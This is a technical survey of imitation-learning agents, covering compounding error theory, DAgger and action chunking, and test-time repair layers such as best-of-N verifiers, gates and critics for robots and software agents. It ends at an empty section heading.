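# Verifiers, self-correction and constrained execution for imitation-trained agents

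## Imitation-trained agents and how their errors grow

Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of a person or program doing a task well. The agent may be a robot arm, a self-driving car or a language model that operates software. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, engineers use supervised learning to fit a model that predicts the action the demonstrator took in each situation. The resulting model, called a policy, maps what the agent observes to its next action. Engineers don't have to define a reward for good behaviour, and the agent doesn't have to experiment on real equipment.

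Such a policy works best in situations that resemble the recordings. In situations unlike them, which are called out-of-distribution, its output may or may not be sensible. An agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, so one mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where another mistake is more likely. Over a long task these mistakes accumulate, which is called compounding error. Engineers have tried to reduce it by changing the training, and also by surrounding the trained model, called the base policy, with components that check, block, replace or undo what it does, called repair layers.

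### Two cloned agents

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to dispense pills by imitation. They recorded 516 demonstrations, about 80 minutes in total, in which an operator used remote control to make the robot tilt the bottle, shake it gently until a single pill dropped onto the cap, and set the bottle upright. They then trained a Diffusion Policy, a type of model that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements, guided by recent camera images. Each training example paired the images with the operator's next movements, and training used no reward or reinforcement learning. Because the demonstrations are successes, they contain very little information about what to do when three pills land on the cap.

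Suppose a company trains a software agent on recordings of its clerks filing expense claims on a website. Each example pairs the page on the screen with the clerk's next click or keystroke, and a language model learns to predict that action. If the model picks the wrong currency on the second page, the site shows a warning box that no clerk ever triggered, and the model still has to output a click. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats ordinary language-model training as the same kind of problem, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token (a word or a piece of one) is the action.

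Developers train today's language-model agents to imitate human text, and often demonstrated runs, but then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to take actions that score well. During this stage, the model encounters situations caused by its own mistakes and can learn something about recovering from them. Results on these agents are therefore weaker evidence about pure imitators than results on a cloned robot policy.

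### From one mistake to many

How bad can compounding get? Take a task of T steps and a policy that errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on course. Assume the worst about what follows: after its first mistake it never gets back on track, and every later step counts as wrong. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is at most ε, and it spoils T − t + 1 steps, counting its own. Summing over all possible t gives

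expected wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 50.5 steps, even though the policy is right 99% of the time. The exact expectation is about 37 steps. The bound is looser because it drops the factor (1 − ε)^(t−1). This argument from the time of the first error follows *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The original result is from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which proved that a cloned policy's shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the task's length. This bound is usually quoted as T²ε.

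If the agent instead recovers from each error after losing at most μ steps, its expected loss is at most μεT, because it makes εT errors on average. With μ = 3 and the same ε and T, the bound is 3 steps instead of 50.5.

The quantity μ is the recoverability of the task. Foster and colleagues define it as the largest drop in expected future reward from replacing one of the expert's actions with any other action, with the expert acting from then on. So μ depends on whether a competent agent could repair the damage. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane has a small μ because a good driver steers back within a second. A dropped glass has a large μ because even an expert can't undo the damage. A cloned policy may still fail to recover where μ is small, because it may lack the expert's skill.

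The T²ε and μεT bounds in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) use different versions of ε. The T²ε bound requires only the error rate on situations the expert visited, while the μεT bound requires the error rate on situations the policy itself gets into. Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations estimates the first rate but gives almost no information about the second.

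Some repair layers lower ε, by stopping wrong actions before they happen. Others lower the cost of an error, which amounts to lowering μ. How much each is worth depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | ε = 0.01, no recovery | ε = 0.005, no recovery | ε = 0.01, each error costs at most 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 37 | 22 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 802 | 30 |

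The entries are expected numbers of wrong steps, exact in the two middle columns and upper bounds in the last. Over ten steps, halving the error rate helps as much as containing each error. Over a thousand steps, halving it helps little, because the agent almost certainly makes an error at some point and then gets every remaining step wrong.

### DAgger

If the error rate on the policy's own states matters most, the obvious remedy is to train on those states, as DAgger (dataset aggregation) does. Ross and colleagues first clone a policy from ordinary demonstrations. They then run the policy, ask the expert for the correct action in each state it visited, add those labelled states to the dataset, train a new policy on all the data, and repeat. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT, at least one of the policies falls short of the expert by no more than μTε plus a constant, where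 ε is the lowest average error any single policy could have achieved on the states visited across all the rounds. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, using policies trained by imitation alone, and it beat the earlier methods on both.

This approach requires an expert on call. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that a human who labels actions without controlling the machine gets no feedback from it, which tends to make the labels worse. They add that the guarantee is of little use in risk-sensitive settings, where a single bad action can do great harm. Their method, AdapMen, hands control to the expert during training whenever the policy's action would reduce expected reward by more than a set threshold. On a driving simulator and Atari games, it came close to expert performance with less expert involvement than earlier methods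 needed.

### Whether the quadratic penalty is real

Ross and Bagnell gave an example of a policy with a given error rate whose loss grows quadratically with the length of the task. Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that behaviour cloning solves this example perfectly after a single demonstration, so the example shows only that *some* policy with that error rate does badly. They then constructed harder tasks to show that, with N demonstrations, |S| possible states and H steps (H is their symbol for T), every learning method loses at least on the order of |S|H²/N on some task. Plain cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic. The lower bound holds even for a learner that can query the expert throughout N practice episodes, so DAgger cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. This is because some states never come up during training, the learner has no data that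 bears on them, and in these constructed tasks a wrong guess there ruins the rest of the run.

But those cases allow an unrelated rule for each time step. Real policies use one network throughout, and Foster and colleagues showed that this changes the answer. The classic argument has two factors of T, one because there are T chances to err and another because an error can spoil up to T steps. Their analysis removes the first factor. Suppose a policy and a deterministic expert start from the same state. They pass through identical states until they first disagree, so the probability that they *ever* disagree is the same whichever one chooses the actions. Training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave the demonstrated action, bounds that probability directly, at a rate of about 1/n for n demonstrations and with no factor for the length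 of the run. The lost reward then grows linearly with the length of the task if every step earns a reward, and does not grow with length if the total reward is fixed.

In their experiments, cloned policies imitated experts trained with reinforcement learning on a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The performance gap between the clones and the experts stayed flat or shrank slightly as the horizon grew. Tests on text generation showed a similar but less clear pattern.

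The result holds only if the policy could in principle represent the expert exactly, the steps share parameters, and the expert is deterministic. If the expert's choices vary at random, the quadratic requirement returns in the worst case when every step earns a reward. People demonstrating a task are not deterministic, so the result only partly applies to human data.

### Errors that grow exponentially

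Counting mistakes, as above, doesn't work for a robot that outputs torques or positions, because its actions never exactly match the expert's. Its error has to be measured by size instead. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in this setting the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a deviation that grows by 5% a step is 131 times its original size after 100 steps.

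The result holds even though the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away if left alone, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In the proof, the learner faces one of two systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy the learner settles on instead destabilises one of the two, and small errors there compound. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid compounding errors in the worst case.

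In the stable case, some methods can limit error growth. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them "open-loop", without consulting new observations. Simchowitz and colleagues compared small policies, trained by imitation only, on a system designed to be hard. A network cloned with squared error drifted badly, a Diffusion Policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. In the long run, random or zero inputs beat all of them, which shows how artificial the system is.

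In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) attribute the benefit of observing the state less often to stability. In a stable system, action errors no larger than δ keep the state within Cδ/(1 − ρ) of where it should be, for constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1, however long the run. This is the continuous counterpart of a small μ. However, the policy's reactions to its own drift can make δ grow. A long enough chunk of actions interrupts that loop and gives the system time to settle. For systems that do not settle by themselves, they show that adding noise to the expert's actions while recording is enough, provided the expert can stabilize the system. The demonstrations then contain corrections, without the repeated querying that DAgger needs. In a simulated running task, cloned policies trained on such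 noisy demonstrations matched those from the iterative methods.

### What else passes for compounding

Two recent experiments suggest that part of the damage blamed on compounding errors instead occurs because the demonstrator acted on information that the policy does not receive.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train experts that controlled a walking dog and a walking humanoid in simulation, with access to the simulator's full state. They then cloned the experts into policies that received only the last three observations. As the task lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, the clones fell further behind the experts, even after correction for task length and average prediction error, though policies trained with DAgger deteriorated less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such effect in similar tasks, where the policies could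 represent their expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification, meaning a policy's inability to represent its expert, may be a more fundamental source of the horizon penalty than shortage of data. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a comparison between two papers rather than a controlled test, but it fits Foster and colleagues' conditions well.

A year later, Zeng and colleagues ran a controlled test of chunking, in which a policy executes several actions before observing again. They trained Diffusion Policies by imitation alone on four simulated tasks, including screwing a leg onto a table, with only the two latest camera frames as input. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often when they executed a moderate number of actions between observations. When the demonstrations came from a script whose actions depended only on what the policy could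 also observe, observing after every action worked best. For the table-leg task, the researchers then gave the script human-like habits that two frames cannot reveal, such as pausing for a hidden number of steps, and longer chunks again worked better. The robot typically failed by hovering over the table leg, repeating plausible alignment movements without ever picking it up.

These results do not fully refute the compounding account, because compounding matters when data are scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even policies imitating the script did better with chunks of four actions. On the table-leg task, three rounds of a DAgger variant, with 40 human-triggered corrections each, fixed missed insertions but not the hovering. Giving policies more history did address the hovering. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations that included the hidden habits, policies with 12 to 20 frames of context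 and short chunks reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Zhang and colleagues had reported a tool-hanging task where chunks helped even without hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suspect this was due to scarce data or to an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time, but the disagreement is unresolved.

The right repair layer depends on the cause of the failure. A policy that has reached unfamiliar states needs a way back to familiar ones. If the policy hovers because it can't tell from two frames how long it has been waiting, it needs more information, and a layer that sees only the same two frames can't provide it.

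### The repair layers

DAgger, noise injection and longer context all require retraining, whereas repair layers leave the base policy unchanged and act while it runs or just after. Repair layers differ in when they act, what information they have, and whether they select, block, edit or undo actions.

A verifier is a model or program that scores, accepts or rejects proposals. Before an action runs, a verifier can choose among several candidates. In best-of-N selection, the base policy produces N candidates and the system executes the one the verifier selects. A gate applies a fixed rule to the proposed action and the current state, and replaces the action with a fallback such as braking if it fails the rule. During a run, an alarm can halt execution, the agent can revise its own plan, a second policy trained on recoveries can take over, or the system can return to a saved earlier state. After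 the run, a verifier can still accept or reject the finished work.

| Layer | When it acts | Information it has | What it does | What it can lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a verifier | Before an action | Often the base policy's own inputs | Selects | ε |
| Gate with a fallback | Before an action | Current state and a fixed rule | Blocks or replaces | ε, for errors the rule covers |
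| Failure alarm | During the run | Recent observations and the policy's outputs | Blocks further actions | μ, if help or a safe stop follows |
| Self-correction | During the run, or on a draft | The model's own output, sometimes feedback from the environment | Edits | Either |
| Corrective policy | After a deviation | Observations, plus training on recoveries | Edits or takes over | μ |
| Rollback | After a detected error | A saved earlier state | Undoes | μ |
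| Check on finished work | After the run | The result | Accepts or rejects | Neither during the run; a rejection can trigger a retry |

Self-correction covers two different things. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its output without outside information, so any improvement has to come from what the model could already have worked out. In self-recovery, the agent fixes its own error using information from the environment, such as the warning box on the expenses page. For a language model, the earlier mistake also stays in the text it conditions on, which can make another mistake more likely.

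Chunking complicates the "before an action" rows. When a policy commits to eight movements at a time, a verifier has one decision to check instead of the eight it would have with a step-by-step policy, and an error early in the chunk may have its full effect before the next check.

Every layer also makes its own mistakes. A false acceptance lets a wrong action or a failed attempt through, leaving ε unchanged. A false alarm rejects correct behaviour. If the replacement is worse, or takes the agent to states the demonstrations never covered, the layer has added an error the base policy would not have made.

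## Choosing the best of several sampled actions

If a cloned policy runs sixteen times on the same camera image, it will usually produce sixteen slightly different movements, because it outputs a probability distribution and each run draws from it. Some of those movements will be better than others. Best-of-N selection exploits this with a simple loop:

1. Record an observation.
2. Sample N candidate actions from the base policy, whose weights stay frozen.
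3. Score each candidate with a verifier.
4. Execute the candidate with the highest score.
5. Go back to step 1.

If each of eight candidates independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, the chance that at least one was acceptable would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Real systems fall well short of this because candidates drawn from the same policy at the same moment tend to succeed or fail together, and because the verifier may not pick an acceptable one.

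### RoboMonkey

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) added this loop to OpenVLA, a 2024 robot policy trained only by imitation. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which means it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one that opens or closes the gripper.

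Training a verifier requires examples of better and worse actions, and demonstrations contain only good ones. Kwok and colleagues produced the worse ones automatically, using Bridge V2, a dataset of over 40,000 recordings of a real robot arm. At each recorded moment they sampled a batch of actions from a policy, reduced the batch to a few distinct ones by clustering, and measured how far each was from the demonstrator's action. They treated the closer action in each pair as the better one. This gave them 20 million comparisons without human labelling.

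The verifier itself is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, modified to output a single score R. Its training follows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into preferences. The model sets the probability that action W beats action L to σ(R_W − R_L), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The full loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( R_W − R_L − α(Δ* − Δ̂)² ).

Here Δ* is the difference between the two actions' distances from the demonstrator, and Δ̂ is the absolute difference between their scores. If the winner scores 2 above the loser, its predicted chance of winning is 88% and the loss without the α term is 0.13. If it scores 2 below, that loss is 2.13. The α term adds a penalty when the gap in scores doesn't match the gap in distances, so actions about equally far from the demonstrator should get similar scores. With α = 0.1, the verifier's F1 score (which combines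 precision and recall) rose from 0.83 to 0.85, while α = 1 lowered it to 0.81.

Kwok and colleagues also trained a verifier to predict the distance directly. On familiar scenes, it performed about as well as the version trained on comparisons. On recordings with unfamiliar instructions and surroundings, the version trained on comparisons chose actions with 6% less error when picking from 64 candidates.

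Drawing many samples from OpenVLA is slow, so at run time RoboMonkey samples only five actions from the policy. It fits a Gaussian distribution to their positions and rotations, then draws sixteen new candidates from that distribution, which takes almost no computation. A majority vote among the original five actions decides whether the gripper opens or closes in all sixteen candidates. The verifier then scores the candidates.

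This shortcut limits what the verifier can repair. If three of the five samples close the gripper too early, every candidate does too. If some samples pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the fitted Gaussian is centred on the obstacle.

The full cycle takes about 650 milliseconds on a single high-end GPU, which allows 1.5 decisions a second. Generating one OpenVLA action takes roughly 130 milliseconds on the same optimised software. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the full cycle may be too slow for tasks that need high-frequency control.

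### How much RoboMonkey helped

The largest gain came on a real robot arm, in four tasks with unfamiliar objects, instructions or distractors. OpenVLA succeeded in 35% of trials alone and 60% with RoboMonkey. In one task, OpenVLA alone never managed to put a banana into a yellow basket, apparently because it could not tell the two yellow objects apart.

Each method had only ten trials per task, so the 25-point gain means 24 successes out of 40 instead of 14. If the trials are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 46 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

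The gains in simulation were smaller. On four tasks in SIMPLER, a simulator built to mimic the Bridge V2 robot, average success rose by 9 percentage points to 47.5%. This figure is somewhat inflated because Kwok and colleagues tried several sample sizes and reported the best one for each task. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, they fine-tuned both the policy and the verifier, and success rose from 49.8% to 56.5% across 500 trials. Success at putting soup and sauce into a basket rose from 36% to 59%, but two tasks involving a moka pot didn't improve.

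### When more candidates make things worse

V-GPS (2024), an earlier verifier, ranks candidates with a value function, which estimates future reward and was trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data. Kwok and colleagues found that OpenVLA did worse with V-GPS than alone, both in simulation and on the real robot (30% against 35%). The real-robot difference is only two trials, but *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports small losses from V-GPS on two different base policies. Both teams were promoting a competing verifier, so a neutral replication would be more convincing.

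Kwok and colleagues also measured how far each verifier's choice was from the demonstrator's action. RoboMonkey's verifier cut this error by 21% when choosing among 64 candidates. V-GPS cut it by 6%, and did worse with more than eight candidates. The measure favours RoboMonkey, whose verifier learned to minimise this distance, but V-GPS's decline with more candidates is still informative.

Picking the highest score out of many favours actions that the verifier overrates. Suppose that true quality and the verifier's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The chosen action is then, on average, ρ × m_N standard deviations better than a random candidate, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

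| Candidates | m_N (perfect verifier) | Gain if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 |

A weak verifier choosing among 64 candidates does little better than a perfect one choosing between two. In this simple model, adding candidates never lowers performance. Performance can fall only if the verifier's worst overestimates are on unusual actions, which larger samples are more likely to include. Choosing among complete attempts has a similar problem when the verifier accepts incorrect ones.

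### Learning from the demonstrator's distance

RoboMonkey's labels come from the same demonstrations used to train the base policy, so they cover only situations the demonstrator visited, and its verifier may have the same gaps as the policy. For example, nobody recorded the right action for a pill-dispensing robot with three pills on the cap, so this method can't generate comparisons for that situation.

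Distance is also a crude measure of quality. If the demonstrator passed an obstacle on the left, an equally good path on the right counts as worse. A one-centimetre error in mid-air counts the same as one at the rim of a cup, where it can determine whether the task succeeds.

The evidence on whether these gaps matter is mixed. RoboMonkey gained more on unfamiliar real tasks than on familiar simulated ones, and Kwok and colleagues conclude that their verifier generalises to unfamiliar situations better than the policy does. That is plausible for new objects and instructions, which the underlying vision-language model may recognise from its earlier training on web data. But the experiments did not deliberately put the robot into the states that follow its own mistakes, and those states matter most for compounding error.

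The verifier's inputs may have limited it as much as its labels did. VeriSpace keeps the distance-based labels but adds depth information so the verifier can locate objects in three dimensions. The verifier also generates a short chain of reasoning about where the objects are and whether the action would bring the task closer to completion. Zhao and colleagues compared it with earlier verifiers on the four SIMPLER tasks, using eight candidates throughout. The table gives average success rates in percent over 200 trials.

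| Verifier | On OpenVLA (2024) | On π0-FAST (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 57.0 |
| V-GPS | 36.0 | 53.5 |
| RoboMonkey | 40.5 | 58.5 |
| VeriSpace | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Both base policies learned by imitation. With 200 trials per entry, the difference between two entries has a standard error of about five points, so only VeriSpace's gain on OpenVLA is clearly larger than the noise. Most of that gain depends on depth. Removing depth lowered success from 55% to 42%, and removing the reasoning step lowered it to 48.5%. The largest improvement, from 28% to 62%, came in stacking cubes, where small spatial errors cause failure.

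On a real robot, VeriSpace raised π0-FAST's average success rate over six tasks from about 57% to 72%, with 50 trials per task. (The paper prints the base policy's average as 58.3%, but its six task results average 57.3%.) VeriSpace helped OpenVLA much less on long simulated tasks, raising success from 53.1% to 53.7%.

### Checking the action against the instruction

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, built a verifier called CoVer to catch errors such as a geometrically perfect grasp of the wrong object. One part of CoVer converts the image and instruction into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a sequence of actions. The score is the similarity between the two lists. CoVer is trained to match each image and instruction to its own action sequence among thousands taken from other recordings. Training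 needs no recorded failures because the sequences from other recordings serve as the wrong answers.

The wrong answers in this scheme mostly come from other scenes and tasks. Training on them should teach a verifier to notice when the robot is heading for the wrong object, but it seems less suited to teaching it to detect a grasp that is a centimetre off.

CoVer also widens the range of candidates. Before the task starts, a vision-language model rewrites the instruction in eight ways, and the base policy proposes five action sequences for each. CoVer picks the wording whose proposals score best on average, then the highest-scoring proposal for that wording.

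The base policy was π0, a 2024 vision-language-action model, fine-tuned by imitation on Bridge V2. Under deliberately awkward instructions in SIMPLER, it succeeded 41.5% of the time on familiar tasks and 29.7% on tasks with unfamiliar objects and clutter. Adding CoVer raised these rates by 16 and 31 percentage points. Using a random rewording without a verifier gave 42.3% and 28.7%, so the gain came from the verifier's selection. RoboMonkey's verifier failed to pick good actions under these instructions, which the researchers attribute to how the instructions differed from its training data.

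The paper mainly compares CoVer with using the same data to retrain the policy. Retraining π0 on reworded instructions raised its success on familiar tasks only to 44%. Retraining and CoVer together reached 65.5%, which appears to be the source of the paper's headline gain of 22 points over retraining. CoVer with the original policy beat retraining alone by 15 points.

On a harder benchmark, CoVer raised the success rate of π0.5, a 2025 successor to π0, from 3.8% to 13.1%. Block stacking, the weakest of the three tasks, rose from 0% to 0.7%. A verifier can help very little when the base policy almost never samples an action that works.

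### Learning from the policy's own results

Another way to avoid judging actions by their distance from the demonstrator's actions is to run the base policy, record whether each run succeeded, and train the verifier on the results. The runs cover the states the policy reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. DAgger also covers these states but needs an expert to label them, whereas this method needs only a record of success or failure.

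Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose among actions sampled from π0.5, which they had fine-tuned on a small set of demonstrations. Their verifier, HDH, estimates the probability that the task will eventually succeed if the robot executes a given candidate now and the base policy takes over afterwards. It has fewer than a million parameters and takes recent observations and actions as input, as well as the current ones. At each decision it chooses between only two candidates.

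On three real tasks, with 50 trials per task and method, average success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. The pooled gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00012), although the gain on one task, taking a cube out of a drawer, could be (p = 0.23). Success at placing a soft toy on a plate rose from 64% to 94%. In the runs the researchers inspected, the base policy sometimes closed the gripper before reaching the toy, while HDH picked candidates that kept approaching it. RoboMonkey's verifier cannot affect when the gripper closes, because the majority vote has already set the gripper action.

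Results in simulation were weaker. On four LIBERO tasks, HDH reached 82.3%, compared with 78.8% for the base policy and 77.5% for a random choice between the two candidates. With 600 episodes per method, the 3.5-point gain over the base policy is only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent. Without the history, the verifier reached 80.3%.

Labels based on a run's final result are coarse. If the robot grasps a mug perfectly and drops it a minute later, the grasp counts as part of a failure. Such errors average out over enough runs, but the verifier can still predict failure quite accurately just by detecting that a run is already going badly. This is useless for choosing between candidate actions, because they all start from the same state.

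*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving more weight to the moments when the choice of action seems to matter. Its verifier learns to separate successful from failed runs. If it learned this perfectly from balanced data, its score would equal log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻), where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are how often a given state and action occur in successful and failed runs. For each moment in the training data, the method samples several candidate actions and computes u, the variance of the policy's internal representations of them. A moment whose u is z standard deviations above the average for its run gets a training weight of e^(βz), where β is a constant. With β = 1, a moment two standard deviations above average counts about 7.4 times as much as an average one.

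They tested the method with sixteen candidates in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The base policies, π0 and π0.5, had learned by imitation. Success rates are in percent:

| Selection | π0 (2024) | π0.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 32.2 | 43.1 |
| Random choice among 16 | 33.0 | 44.1 |
| Outcome-trained verifier, equal weights | 34.9 | 50.6 |
| DIVER | 38.1 | 54.7 |

On a real robot with π0.5, the success rate rose from 58.3% with one sample to 65.6% with equal weights and 71.9% with DIVER, over 96 episodes each. On LIBERO-Long, the success rate of DIVER with π0 kept rising with more candidates, from 84.0% with four to 89.3% with 32. The base policy reached 83.5%.

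None of these papers compares a distance-trained verifier with one trained on the base policy's results using the same candidates, so it is unclear which kind of label is better. Outcome labels fit the goal more closely, and the controls against random choice make their gains easier to trust, but they require failures. The real-robot version of HDH used 150 runs of up to 40 seconds each, which is practical with soft toys but much less so with glass. HDH also needs a separate verifier for each task, while DIVER uses one for all the tasks in a benchmark.

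### Whether a good candidate was there to choose

When selection fails to help, either none of the candidates was better or the verifier missed one that was. Task success alone can't distinguish these causes. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by executing every candidate.

Yuan and colleagues used Cosmos Policy as their base policy. This 2026 model, a video generator fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, outputs actions together with predicted images of their consequences. The researchers saved the simulator's state at 48 decisions in RoboCasa tasks and sampled sixteen candidate actions at each. For each candidate, they restored the saved state, executed the candidate, and let the same policy finish the task.

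Choosing randomly among the candidates succeeded 68.9% of the time. An oracle that always picked a successful candidate when there was one succeeded 79.2% of the time. A verifier making one such choice could therefore have gained at most about 10 points over random choice.

That gap came from six of the 48 decisions. At the other 42, either all sixteen candidates succeeded or all sixteen failed, so the choice made no difference. At the six, an average of 17.7% of candidates succeeded, so a random choice would succeed 17.7% of the time, while the oracle always succeeds. Averaged over all 48 decisions, the oracle's gain is (6/48) × (1 − 0.177), or 10.3 points.

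The scores that Yuan and colleagues tested recovered none of it. At the six decisions that mattered, neither Cosmos Policy's own estimate of future reward nor a vision-language model judging progress from the predicted images picked a successful candidate. A simple measure of image similarity picked one. Random choice would also have picked about one, so six decisions are too few to show that the scores are worse than chance. In a second test, with 64 decisions spread over whole runs, random choice reached 50.2%, the reward estimate 51.6% and the oracle 59.4%.

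Yuan and colleagues also tested seventeen scoring rules on complete tasks, using each rule to choose among four candidates at every decision. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% for a single sample. However, they fitted none of these rules to success and failure labels from RoboCasa, whereas HDH and DIVER learned from such labels. The study is therefore stronger evidence against reusing scores built for other purposes, such as judging video quality, than against verifiers in general.

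The gain over a whole task could also exceed 10 points, because that gap measures the effect of a single choice, after which the base policy continued without help. HDH chose between only two candidates, but it could do so up to 75 times in a 40-second episode on the real robot. Each choice affected what the robot encountered next, so small advantages can add up.

When good candidates are missing, making the candidate movements more varied isn't enough to supply them. When Yuan and colleagues selected the four most widely spaced of 32 candidates at each decision, the oracle did no better than with the first four. This result is a reason for caution about DIVER, which treats disagreement among candidates as a sign that the choice matters. It doesn't contradict DIVER's results, because DIVER uses disagreement to compare different moments in a run, while Yuan and colleagues varied it within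 a single moment.

### Using the policy's own confidence

In *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) choose among sampled actions without a separate verifier. They argue that picking the action with the highest probability under the policy works poorly, because fine-tuned policies often concentrate so much probability on one action that repeated samples are nearly identical. Their method, MG-Select, instead measures how much the instruction and the robot's joint readings influence the policy's prediction.

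The policy writes each action as a series of tokens. At every token, MG-Select computes the policy's probabilities twice, once with all inputs and once with the instruction, the joint readings or both hidden. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q log(Q/P), where Q is the distribution with hidden inputs and P is the one with full inputs. For example, if there are two possible tokens and Q is 50/50, the divergence is 0.51 when P is 90/10 and 0.02 when P is 60/40. MG-Select adds up these values over the action and picks the candidate with the highest total. The first token contributes the same amount to every candidate, so the totals differ only because each candidate's earlier tokens change the later predictions.

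Jang and colleagues tested MG-Select mainly on π0-FAST, fine-tuned by imitation. On eight pick-and-place tasks in RoboCasa, with 30 demonstrations per task, selection alone raised success from 5.3% to 7.2%. Their main reported improvement, to 14.2%, also required retraining the policy with some inputs hidden, so it did not come from adding selection to an unchanged policy. With 300 demonstrations, selection alone raised success from 43.2% to 46.5%.

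Other teams obtained inconsistent results. Zhao and colleagues found a gain of 5 points for π0-FAST on LIBERO but only half a point on SIMPLER. In RoboCasa, Park and colleagues found that MG-Select raised π0.5 from 43.1% to 51.3% but lowered π0 from 32.2% to 28.6%. Confidence is only useful if the policy tends to be right when it is confident, since a policy that has confidently learned to hover over a table leg will keep hovering.

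### The time available for choosing

A robot can't pause for long to choose an action, but with chunking it only has to choose once per group of actions. HDH's robot executes 15 actions a second in groups of eight, so each group lasts about half a second. It requests the next group slightly before the current one ends.

Small verifiers fit easily within this window. HDH added about 5% to the time per decision in simulation, and DIVER's verifier takes about a millisecond. Hsieh and colleagues also tried OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-6 as judges of the same two candidates. GPT-5 took a median of 28 seconds per decision and GPT-6 took 7, including network delays. Neither achieved higher average success than HDH, although GPT-5 was tested on only 60 episodes.

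Engineers can avoid repeated sampling and verification by distilling the verifier's choices into the policy, which means fine-tuning the policy on the actions the verifier selected. A single sample should then be about as good as the action the verifier used to select. But the policy also learns any actions the verifier wrongly preferred. Distillation also tends to make the policy's samples more alike, which leaves a later verifier less to choose from.

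### Critics for software agents

Software agents can use the same loop. When the expense-claim agent from the previous section reaches the currency field, it could propose several clicks, and a verifier could score each one before the agent carries any of them out. Developers usually call such a verifier a step-level critic, and it may also explain what is wrong with a proposal. Web-Shepherd and GUI-Critic-R1, both from 2025, are examples.

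RoboMonkey's labelling method would not transfer well to software agents. A robot movement that is a centimetre from the demonstrator's is often nearly as good, but a click that lands a centimetre from the right button may press "Delete" instead of "Save". A critic for software has to learn which element the click would activate and what would happen next. Labels based on whether the whole task succeeded avoid this problem, but as in robotics, it is hard to work out which step caused a failure.

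A seven-second check is too slow for a moving robot arm but tolerable before a software agent submits an expense claim, so a large general-purpose model can serve as the software agent's critic. If every candidate action is bad, the agent can also use the critic's written criticism to generate a new proposal instead of settling for the least bad one.

The robot gains are weak evidence of how much software agents would improve, most of which have also been trained with reinforcement learning. A software agent's candidate actions may also all be based on the same misunderstanding. If the agent has misread the receipt, all eight candidates may select the same wrong currency, and a critic that is given only the web page cannot detect the error.

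## Rules that block or replace an action before it runs

A gate can reject every candidate action, whereas a verifier that ranks candidates has to pick one even when all are bad. A gate is usually a few lines of ordinary code that test an explicit condition, while a learned alarm estimates from past data whether something is going wrong.

Systems respond to a rejection in one of two ways. Software agents can usually wait, so the gate returns the reason and the agent proposes another action. A moving car needs an action at once, so the system substitutes a fallback, such as braking in its lane.

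### What a gate can enforce

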